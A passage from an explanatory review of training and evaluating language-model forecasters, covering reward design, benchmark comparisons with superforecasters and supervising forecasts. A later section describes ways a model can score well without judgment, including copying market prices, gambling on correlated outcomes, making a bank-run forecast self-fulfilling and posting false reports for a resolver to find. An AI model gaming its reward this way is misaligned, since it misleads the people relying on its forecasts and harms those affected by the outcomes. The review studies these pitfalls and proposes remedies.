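The model still does best by setting q equal to c, because the extra c doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because c + c² rises with c. But a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is now worth 0.11 if the model states 10 percent confidence, and 0.07 if it states 30 percent. The guess beats "Unknown" as long as the stated confidence is below about 43 percent. With the combined reward, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

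### Making the reward less noisy

Even a well-designed reward is noisy if it depends on a single outcome. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to forecast which team will win an American football game in progress. Training it on who won failed, so they tried to reduce the noise by basing the reward on an estimate of how often teams in similar situations had won past games.

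If that estimate is right, the best forecast is the same as before, but the model no longer needs hundreds of noisy outcomes to learn it. For an event with a 20 percent chance, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, while an average over 100 similar past situations has a standard deviation of 4. In the ceasefire example, if forecasts were rewarded for closeness to a correct estimate of 20 percent, the two rollouts that forecast 20 percent would earn the highest reward every time.

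But the estimate accounts only for the factors the researchers used to define a similar situation. If they left out injuries, for example, the reward would penalise a model for correctly lowering its forecast when the quarterback gets hurt. Singh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market, but its Brier score only matched that of a simple statistical table. The market's score remained slightly better, which the researchers attribute to live information from the game. The method also needs many comparable cases, and there are far fewer wars like the one in Ukraine than there are football games.

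Singh and colleagues report a second problem: ordinary training corrupted the model's written reasoning. GRPO normally applies a rollout's advantage to every word in it, so a lucky outcome reinforces bad arguments along with the forecast. They prevented this either by having the model forecast without writing any reasoning, or by letting it reason but applying the training adjustments only to the forecast. With the second method, the forecast still followed from the reasoning.

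Other researchers train on the whole rollout and still get better scores. But better scores don't show that the reasoning is sound, because the reward doesn't measure it. Bereket and Leskovec similarly note that their biology model's calibrated predictions didn't necessarily come from careful reasoning about uncertainty. This is a serious problem if people plan to supervise a model by reading its explanations.

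Applying the training adjustments only to the final probability protects the reasoning, but the model then gets no direct feedback on how to reason better. *AlphaBet*'s model also learns which articles to search for and read, which it couldn't do under that restriction.

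## How well do trained forecasters perform?

A better average score is evidence of better forecasting only if the test had enough questions. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and their average Brier scores differ by 0.005. For that gap to be statistically significant, they need about

(1.96 × s / 0.005)²

questions, where s is the standard deviation, from question to question, of the gap between their scores.

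Results from Turtel and colleagues give a plausible range for s. Their best model beat OpenAI's o1 by 0.011 over 1,265 questions, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, which implies that s was between 0.15 and 0.20. With s in that range, a gap of 0.005 would need about 3,500 to 6,100 questions to reach significance. Even then, a real gap of this size would miss significance half the time. Reducing that risk to one in five takes roughly twice as many questions. If the two forecasters answer different questions, each needs about 16,000. Comparing forecasters who nearly always agree takes fewer questions, because s is smaller.

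Most tests are much smaller than this. With 300 questions, the gap has to be about 0.02 to be statistically significant, and with 100 it has to be 0.03 to 0.04. Questions about the same event also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

The studies also report their results on different scales:

| Score | Range | Better | Score for knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
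| Brier, yes-or-no | 0 to 1 | Lower | 0.25 |
| Brier, several options | 0 to 2 | Lower | 0.75 with four options |
| Brier, free-text answers | −1 to 1 | Higher | 0 |
| Metaculus baseline (a rescaled log score) | Up to 100 | Higher | 0 |
| ForecastBench's Brier Index | 0 to 100 | Higher | 50 |

### Small models against large ones

Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had a Brier score of 0.215 on their Polymarket test questions. Training on 10,000 earlier questions, with news headlines for each, improved this to 0.199. A version also trained on 100,000 questions generated from data such as news articles scored 0.190 when the researchers averaged seven of its forecasts. The much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151. Together, training and averaging closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

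The researchers also simulated bets. On every question, each model bought one share of whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, paying an extra cent to cover costs. The trained model made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. A model can make money even if its forecasts are worse than the market's. For example, if the true probability is 60 percent, the market price implies 50 and the model forecasts 80, the model has the larger error but still buys the underpriced side, and gains 9 cents per share on average after costs.

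If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14 in either direction, so it probably doesn't explain the $52 profit but may explain the $13 lead over o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 percent. The untrained model made money too, so some of these prices may have been easy to beat, perhaps because few people were trading. The simulation also assumes that every share was available at about the last quoted price.

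Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B from Qwen3-8B on their OpenForesight questions and questions from Metaculus, with up to five news article excerpts per question. They tested it on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that hadn't supplied any training questions. It got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, although some larger models named the right answer more often.

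That advantage didn't extend to every type of question. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b did clearly better than OpenForecaster. The improvement from training also varied by subject. On the researchers' validation set, accuracy rose from 22 to 33 percent on world news but stayed at 43 percent on sport. The world-news result is weak evidence because it comes from only 20 questions.

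*AlphaBet* later tried the same training method on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and tested whether the model could find its own evidence. Its Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 2) worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo's test events but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another benchmark, FutureX. The trained model used its search and other tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. It had practised on excerpts already selected for it, which may have taught it to do less research.

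### Does prepared evidence limit what training can achieve?

Mantic, a British forecasting company, also trained a model on prepared evidence. It described the experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. Mantic's research agents gathered and summarised information on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the company then trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast from those summaries.

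On questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The probability the model typically assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 65 to 69 percent. Forecasting 18.8 percent on every question, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

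Training added about 7 points when the model had research summaries and Mantic's forecasting tools, but only about 3 without them. The trained model without them never caught up with the untrained model that had them, so in this experiment research and tools helped more than training did. The training questions ran until December 2025, months after the test period, so the model may have picked up hints about how some of the test events turned out.

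One independent developer argues that prepared summaries limit what training can achieve. The developer's early models improved and then levelled off, at a point that depended on how long the summaries were. Later, the developer let DeepSeek V3.1 look things up during training, using tools limited to past information, and its scores kept improving. The evidence is the developer's own backtest on 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, and the developer kept changing the tools and training questions. The developer also acknowledges that the model still doesn't beat the best systems.

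*AlphaBet* is a better-controlled test of a model that does its own research. The study trained GLM-4.5-Air on 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events, most of which the model forecast on several dates. On each date, the model could search a news archive, open articles and run code before giving a probability for every option. Each forecast received its own reward after the event resolved.

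On 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo, this training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. On 343 events from FutureX, it improved the score from 0.612 to 0.528. Spreading probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, so the untrained model did only slightly better than that on Forecast-Dojo. The trained model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, which scored 0.624 and 0.497. The trained model was still well behind the crowd. On Forecast-Dojo, it typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

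Training on several dates per event seems to have helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored worse on Forecast-Dojo, at 0.668 compared with 0.626. The difference was largest when more than two weeks remained, at 0.072, and was 0.017 in the last three days. But the single-date version had about a quarter as many different tasks to train on, so the benefit may have come from a greater variety of tasks rather than from returning to the same event.

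The researchers also let the model keep a notebook from one date to the next, but this didn't improve its scores. They suspect this is because a note that helps a later forecast earns no reward when the model writes it.

### Finding evidence and using it

To find out how much of the gain came from finding better evidence and how much from using it better, *AlphaBet*'s researchers ran an evidence-swap test. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before training and those it found afterwards. They then gave each set to four models that had no search tools, and also had the models forecast without any articles. These are the Brier scores:

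| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles found after training than with those found before. These models included two from other companies, so the trained model had found evidence that was more useful in general, not just better suited to its own way of forecasting. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Better use of the evidence therefore contributed about four times as much to the improvement as better research did.

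Some of that improvement had nothing to do with reading, because the trained version still did better by 0.035 without any articles. The untrained version's score of 0.801 was worse than the 0.771 it would have got by spreading probability evenly, which suggests it was overconfident. Correcting that overconfidence is useful, but only about 0.025 of the improvement is left to attribute to better use of evidence.

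The table also leaves out part of the overall gain. The untrained model did worse when it had to find articles and forecast in the same session (0.731) than when it only had to read the articles it had found (0.702). The trained model did about equally well either way. Training may have helped it keep track of a long session, or simply give a usable answer at the end.

Prepared evidence could still limit how well the models forecast, since articles improved every model's score by at least 0.1. But learning to search added little in this experiment. A larger archive, or a model with more to learn about research, might give a different result.

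### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half are about data series such as stock prices. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

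Cassi AI built the top system. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model processes their reasoning to produce a final answer. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

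A test can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because it has too little data, and the human data here are very limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench compares humans and AI systems with the market price on the questions they each answered.

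By that measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 and Cassi beat it by 0.0220. The gap of 0.0047 is almost the same as in the example at the start of this section, and about half the standard error of the superforecasters' score. Even if Cassi's score had no error, confirming a gap that small would take more than 700 resolved human market questions.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

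Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its comparison gets less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

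### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest with better controls. A team of ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answers some of the same questions as AI bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combines the forecasts of each team, and compares the two. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

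| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3 percent, and the p-value is 0.935. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but these results don't show who is ahead now, because the spring contest had only 99 shared questions and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

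The best individual humans still ranked above the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus found that small teams of bots did better than single bots. The top spring bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots lowered the team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

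On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to people and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reported that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup isn't a controlled comparison of humans and AI. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and points go to those who are closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a bot that can forecast early and update every question with little effort. The order can also change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, when bots were first, fourth and fifth and humans were second and third. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting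 company Preseen, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

### How much of this is due to training?

The leading systems' results are weak evidence that training on outcomes works, because many of these systems use general models not trained specifically to forecast. Mantic says that using such models was the most successful approach in tournaments up to early 2026, and that its own 2025 results came without forecasting-specific training. Some newer systems include models trained to forecast. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, combines its own trained models with commercial ones, so its ranking doesn't show how much the training contributed.

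Better general models explain part of the progress. In the evidence-swap test, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623 using articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before training. The trained GLM-4.5-Air scored about the same, 0.626, using its own research. Replacing the model that made the forecast therefore worked about as well as all of *AlphaBet*'s training.

Changing the procedure a model follows can also improve its forecasts. *AlphaBet* tested BLF, a method in which the model keeps an explicit record of its beliefs as it searches. Without any training, BLF improved GLM-4.5-Air's score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.671 (lower is better), more than half the improvement that training achieved. On FutureX, it achieved about a quarter of the improvement from training.

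The results of Metaculus's own bots suggest that these procedures now matter more than they used to. Each bot uses a general model with essentially the same simple prompt, usually with a news search. One based on o1 won the bot tournament in early 2025. By spring 2026, none made the top ten, and only one made the top 20. The winner that spring ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined multiple forecasts, though nobody has shown which of its features accounted for its win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

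Training may still add something to a system that already has good research and several strong models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model helped because its errors differed from those of the other models. But Mantic seems to have chosen this combination using the test questions, which would exaggerate the benefit. Mantic would need to test the combination on new questions to confirm the benefit.

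All of these contests favour short-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that ForecastBench's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over AI on questions that take years to resolve, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

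## How can a forecaster score well without good judgment?

Even when no outcomes have leaked, a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with judgment. For example, a short program that copied Polymarket's price for each question would have beaten every model that Turtel and colleagues tested.

### Copying the crowd

Crowd forecasts can appear in a language model's search results and training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. If a model was trained on those bets or retrieved them, comparing it with the crowd is circular. Comparing two models may also be unfair, because the one with later training data was probably trained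 on more human forecasts.

On some tests, a forecaster can get the best possible score by copying the crowd. The same paper notes that ForecastBench scored answers to unresolved questions against the crowd forecast, so a system that retrieved the current market price would get top marks on those questions.

A model that relies on copying should do worse on questions that few people have discussed. The independent developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 found that training on prices from busy prediction markets brought fast improvement on similar questions, but the improvement transferred poorly to others. The developer suspects that busy markets attract so much commentary that the model learns to look for a good forecast online instead of working one out. The developer gives no figures for the comparison, and the poor transfer could equally be due to the narrow range of subjects that busy markets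 cover.

One remedy is to keep the model from seeing a crowd forecast, either by blocking prediction-market pages or by asking questions that nobody trades on. Blocking is imperfect because journalists quote betting odds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests instead giving the model the market's forecast and measuring only how much the model improves on it, so that copying the market scores zero.

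The drawback of comparing a model's score with the market's is noise. Suppose the true probability of an event is 70 percent, the model's forecast is also 70 percent, and the market's is 60 percent. The model's Brier score is better than the market's by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, so its average lead is only 0.01. It would take about 340 questions like this for the lead to reach twice its standard error.

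This remedy works for testing but has no effect on training with GRPO. The market's score is the same for every rollout on a question, so it cancels out when the training program subtracts the group's average. GRPO will still reinforce a rollout that copies the market if the other rollouts do worse. To stop a model from learning to copy, researchers have to hide the market's forecast from it during training.

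### Answering with the base rate

Most forecasting questions resolve no. If 28 percent of a set resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 28 percent every time gets an average Brier score of

0.28 × 0.72² + 0.72 × 0.28² = 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20

This is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, and it takes no knowledge of any of the events.

The choice of baseline changes how published scores compare. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 28.5 percent of the test questions resolved yes, so a forecast of 28.5 percent on every question would have scored 0.204. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.186 before training and 0.165 after training on the Brier reward. The untrained model had already made three quarters of the trained model's improvement over 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50 percent, but less than half of its improvement over 0.204.

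The paper also reports the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing gets 0.5, giving every question the same answer can't improve the score, and lowering every forecast by the same rule doesn't change it. Training on the Brier reward raised this measure from 0.725 to 0.751, so the model became only slightly better at telling which events would happen.

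There is a good case that using base rates is part of judgment rather than a shortcut. Most ambitious plans run late and most threatened wars don't start, and a forecaster who forgets this will overreact to dramatic headlines. Finding the right base rate also takes skill. Someone forecasting a ceasefire could look at how often wars stop within three months, or at how often they stop once both sides are negotiating, and the two rates may be very different.

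The objection is that the 28 percent figure reflects how people write questions rather than anything about wars or plans. If a question asked whether the fighting would continue, instead of whether it would stop, relying on it would push the forecast in the wrong direction. On a set where half the questions resolve yes, always answering 28 percent scores 0.30, which is worse than always answering 50 percent.

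A forecaster can score well by learning how often the questions in a set resolve yes, but this shortcut fails when somebody writes the questions differently. A good forecaster does use the base rate for a type of event, because that rate is evidence. The test in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* can't separate the two, because 27.0 percent of the training questions resolved yes, almost the same share as in the test questions. Researchers could separate them by changing the share of yes answers, or with a consistency check that asks both whether an event will happen and whether it won't.

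Base rates can also make calibration misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 100 cardinals choosing one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance has perfect calibration. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful, even though its calibration is worse because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first, where lower is better.

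The Brier score has a flaw too, because it doesn't account for how much each event matters. Take 50 events with a 50 percent chance and 50 with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives each of the others a 50 percent chance scores 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives each rare event a 5 percent chance but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others gets 0.099 overall. The second forecaster wins, even if the rare events are disasters that a government badly wants to foresee.

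### Gambling for first place

Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one election between two candidates, each with a 50 percent chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 50 percent to every question and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks a candidate and answers every question with 0 or 100 percent, as if that candidate were certain to win. The gambler scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. The gambler's average score of 0.5 is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If two gamblers back different candidates, one of them will always beat the honest forecaster.

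A smaller gamble also works. A forecaster who says 60 or 40 percent instead of 100 or 0 scores either 0.16 or 0.36. The average is 0.26, only 0.01 worse than an honest forecaster's, and the gambler still gets the better score half the time.

Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent. As a result, well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident.

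Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest also admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning".

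A model can benefit from the same effect without any strategy. If a company tests 20 models on one year's questions and keeps the best, it will tend to choose a model whose biases happened to suit that year. It's unclear whether current models make linked bets of this kind, because their forecasts on related questions aren't very consistent.

A lucky gambler is hard to detect from one set of results. Someone who backed the right candidate in the election example would have perfect calibration and discrimination. Such luck shouldn't continue over later events, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because questions that resolve at different times might still depend on the same election.

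Adding questions about the same period doesn't solve the problem either. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) point out that if all events are perfectly correlated, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions it includes. They prove that a contest can still work if each event is strongly tied to only a limited number of others. But if that number doubles, their guarantee requires four times as many questions.

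### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't always make honesty the single best strategy if it picks its winner without any randomness. They therefore propose a lottery, called ELF, in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

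where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Forecasters can't change the other scores, so they get the best chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which means reporting honestly. With several questions, ELF averages these chances, and honesty remains the best strategy even if the events are correlated.

In the election example, with one honest forecaster and one gambler, the honest forecaster has a 37.5 percent chance of winning if the gambler guesses right and an 87.5 percent chance otherwise. The average is 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if the prize goes to the best score.

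The drawback is that luck decides most large contests. In a contest with n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2 percent of the time against 99 others. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster, but this guarantee requires independent events, so it doesn't cover the election example.

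I-ELF also needs a lot of questions. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the number of questions it needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They propose another lottery, in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises exponentially with their total score. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, so going from 100 entrants to 10,000 roughly doubles it. The drawback is that forecasters may gain by slightly misreporting their beliefs, though not by exaggerating a lot.

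### Choosing easy questions and late dates

In an open tournament, people can improve their scores by answering late. Anyone who joined the ceasefire question in its last week and gave the obvious answer would have had a nearly perfect score.

A forecaster can also score well by choosing easy questions. Suppose Ana answers only questions about events with a 5 percent chance. She says 5 percent, as everyone else does, and averages 0.0475. Ben answers only questions about events with a 50 percent chance. He says 50 percent and averages 0.25, while everyone else says 70 percent and averages 0.29. Ana's score is much better than Ben's, although only Ben has shown better judgment than other forecasters.

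Comparing forecasts made on the same question and the same date fixes this. Ana then gets 0, Ben gets 0.04, and the person who joined the ceasefire question in its last week gets almost nothing. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) designed similar payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others, an idea later used in ELF.

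Relative scores still let a forecaster choose to answer only when the others seem to be wrong. Spotting those cases is a valuable skill for a trader, but it is weak evidence of how the forecaster would do on questions chosen by someone else. Requiring a language model to answer every question removes that choice, but the experimenter still picks the questions, and a set full of easy ones will make every model look good.

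### Reading the answer in the wording

Questions generated from news reports can give away their answers through their wording, like the one about a body in a Detroit trash can. To measure how much the wording gives away, the researchers in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions from their text alone. They then tested it on later questions:

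| Questions | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Published set generated from news, four options | Up to 80% | 25% |
| Same method with newer models and better prompts, four options | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold, yes-or-no | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus, yes-or-no | 55% | 50% |

These descriptions follow the paper's appendix. The main text instead attributes the 80 percent figure to yes-or-no questions. That result would be less extreme, but still far too high for a model that knows nothing about the events. Questions written by people contain fewer clues, but apparently still some.

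One partial fix is to add a slightly altered copy of each question with the opposite answer, so that yes and no are equally common. But the copies can still be oddly specific, and a model may learn to tell which details are real, so it is safer to write the questions before the events happen.

### Making the forecast come true

A forecaster can also improve its score by changing the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a probability of r, the chance of a run becomes

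f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

At 10, 60 and 90 percent, publishing the forecast produces exactly the probability it states. The researchers call these forecasts fixed points and treat them as the honest answers. But none of them gets the best expected score:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
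| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement raises the chance of a run to about 95 percent, so the forecast still overstates the risk by about 5 percentage points. The bank would probably have survived if the AI had announced a 10 percent chance instead.

Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes dishonest even though an honest one exists. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules penalise errors vastly more near some probabilities than near others, so a model trained on one might learn very little where the penalties are small. For questions with three or more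 outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

A better remedy is a training method that treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. In the bank example, the newspaper could publish a forecast, observe how often runs follow, and use that frequency as its next forecast. If the first forecast were 50 percent, the next would be 47.6 percent, and later ones would keep falling towards 10 percent. If the first were 70 percent, later ones would rise towards 90 percent. Either way, the forecasts end up matching how often runs happen, and the method doesn't favour runs for being easy to predict. But it doesn't favour the bank's survival either, so a first forecast of 70 percent still leads to a 90 percent chance of a run.

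Training on past events avoids the incentive to influence outcomes, because no forecast can change what has already happened. The danger is greater for models that earn rewards on live questions, especially if many people read their forecasts or the models can act themselves. So far, the evidence for this danger comes only from proofs and simple simulations. Xu and colleagues list feedback between published forecasts and outcomes as an open problem.

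### Influencing the resolver

A forecaster may find it easier to change the recorded answer than the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways, so a wrong answer can remain on record even when real money depends on it.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* keeps the forecast from the resolver, but an agent that can publish on the web could still post a false report for the resolver to find. For live questions, the rules should therefore name a source that the agent can't edit, and a person should check any resolution that depends on a single obscure page.

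## Can a forecast be supervised before its outcome is known?

An analyst who receives a model's forecast usually has to decide whether to rely on it long before the outcome is known. Repeating the model's research is often impractical. De Neufville says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and mentions an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The analyst needs a way to judge the forecast that takes less work than repeating the research.

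Scalable oversight is AI researchers' term for the problem of how people, or weaker models, can supervise systems more capable than they are. On many questions of judgment, nobody ever finds out whether the supervisor was right. With a forecast, researchers can eventually use the outcome to grade both the supervisor and the forecaster.

### Grading the supervisor

An experiment could work like this:

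1. A strong model forecasts several hundred live questions and explains its reasoning.
2. A supervisor, either a person or a weaker model, gives a probability for each question before seeing the strong model's work.
3. The supervisor reads the strong model's forecast and reasoning, then gives a final probability.
4. The experimenter locks all the answers. When the questions resolve, the same proper scoring rule grades the supervisor's first and final probabilities and the strong model's forecasts.

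A supervisor who copies a stronger model's forecasts will improve a lot without catching any of its mistakes. To show that supervision helped, the supervisor's final probabilities therefore have to beat the model's forecasts, not just the supervisor's own first attempts. They should also beat a simple average of the two, because averaging reduces noise without any supervision.

Three more controls would help explain the result. Some supervisors should see the forecast without the reasoning, to test whether the reasoning helps. Others should get extra time and the same search tools but none of the strong model's work, to test whether a second look is enough. Finally, on a random share of questions, the strong model should argue for a probability that the experimenter has changed, say from 30 to 60 percent. A good supervisor will correct those forecasts and mostly leave the unaltered ones alone.

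Outcomes are a noisy check on the supervisor too. If a supervisor correctly prefers a forecast of 70 percent to one of 90 percent, it takes about 84 such questions for the better forecast's lead in score to reach twice its standard error. If the rival forecast is 80 percent, it takes about 340 questions.

### Checking forecasts against each other

A supervisor can catch some mistakes immediately by asking related questions. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance that a ceasefire will begin this year, a 50 percent chance that it will last 30 days if it does, and a 30 percent chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply that the third should be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, so at least one of the three is wrong.

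If the model had to trade at those prices, someone could make a guaranteed profit. Each contract pays a dollar if its event happens, and the contract on whether a ceasefire would last is refunded if none begins. The trader makes three bets, with these profits in cents:

| Bet | Begins and lasts | Begins and collapses | Never begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one contract on "begins and lasts" at 30 | −70 | +30 | +30 |
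| Buy one contract on "lasts, if it begins" at 50 | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Buy half a contract on "begins" at 40 | +30 | +30 | −20 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The trader makes 10 cents whatever happens, which matches the gap between 30 and 20 percent. If the third forecast had been too low instead, the trader could have made the opposite bets.

Doubling the bets doubles the profit, so a measure of inconsistency has to limit the betting somehow. Paleka and colleagues do this by imagining a trader who can move each forecast from f to a new value p, and earns

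ln(p/f), if the event happens
ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)), if it doesn't

A conditional forecast earns nothing if its condition isn't met. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For the ceasefire forecasts it is 0.013, which the trader gets by moving them to about 43, 57 and 25 percent, which are consistent with each other. The researchers count a set of forecasts as failing if it scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for giving an event 50 percent and its opposite 60. Errors near 0 and 100 percent raise the score more. Giving an event 89 percent and its opposite 1 percent scores 0.057, although the total is also ten points away from 100.

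Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight language models. They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had resolved by August 2024. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
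| A, B given A, and both together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A, B, and both together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A, B, and at least one of them | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

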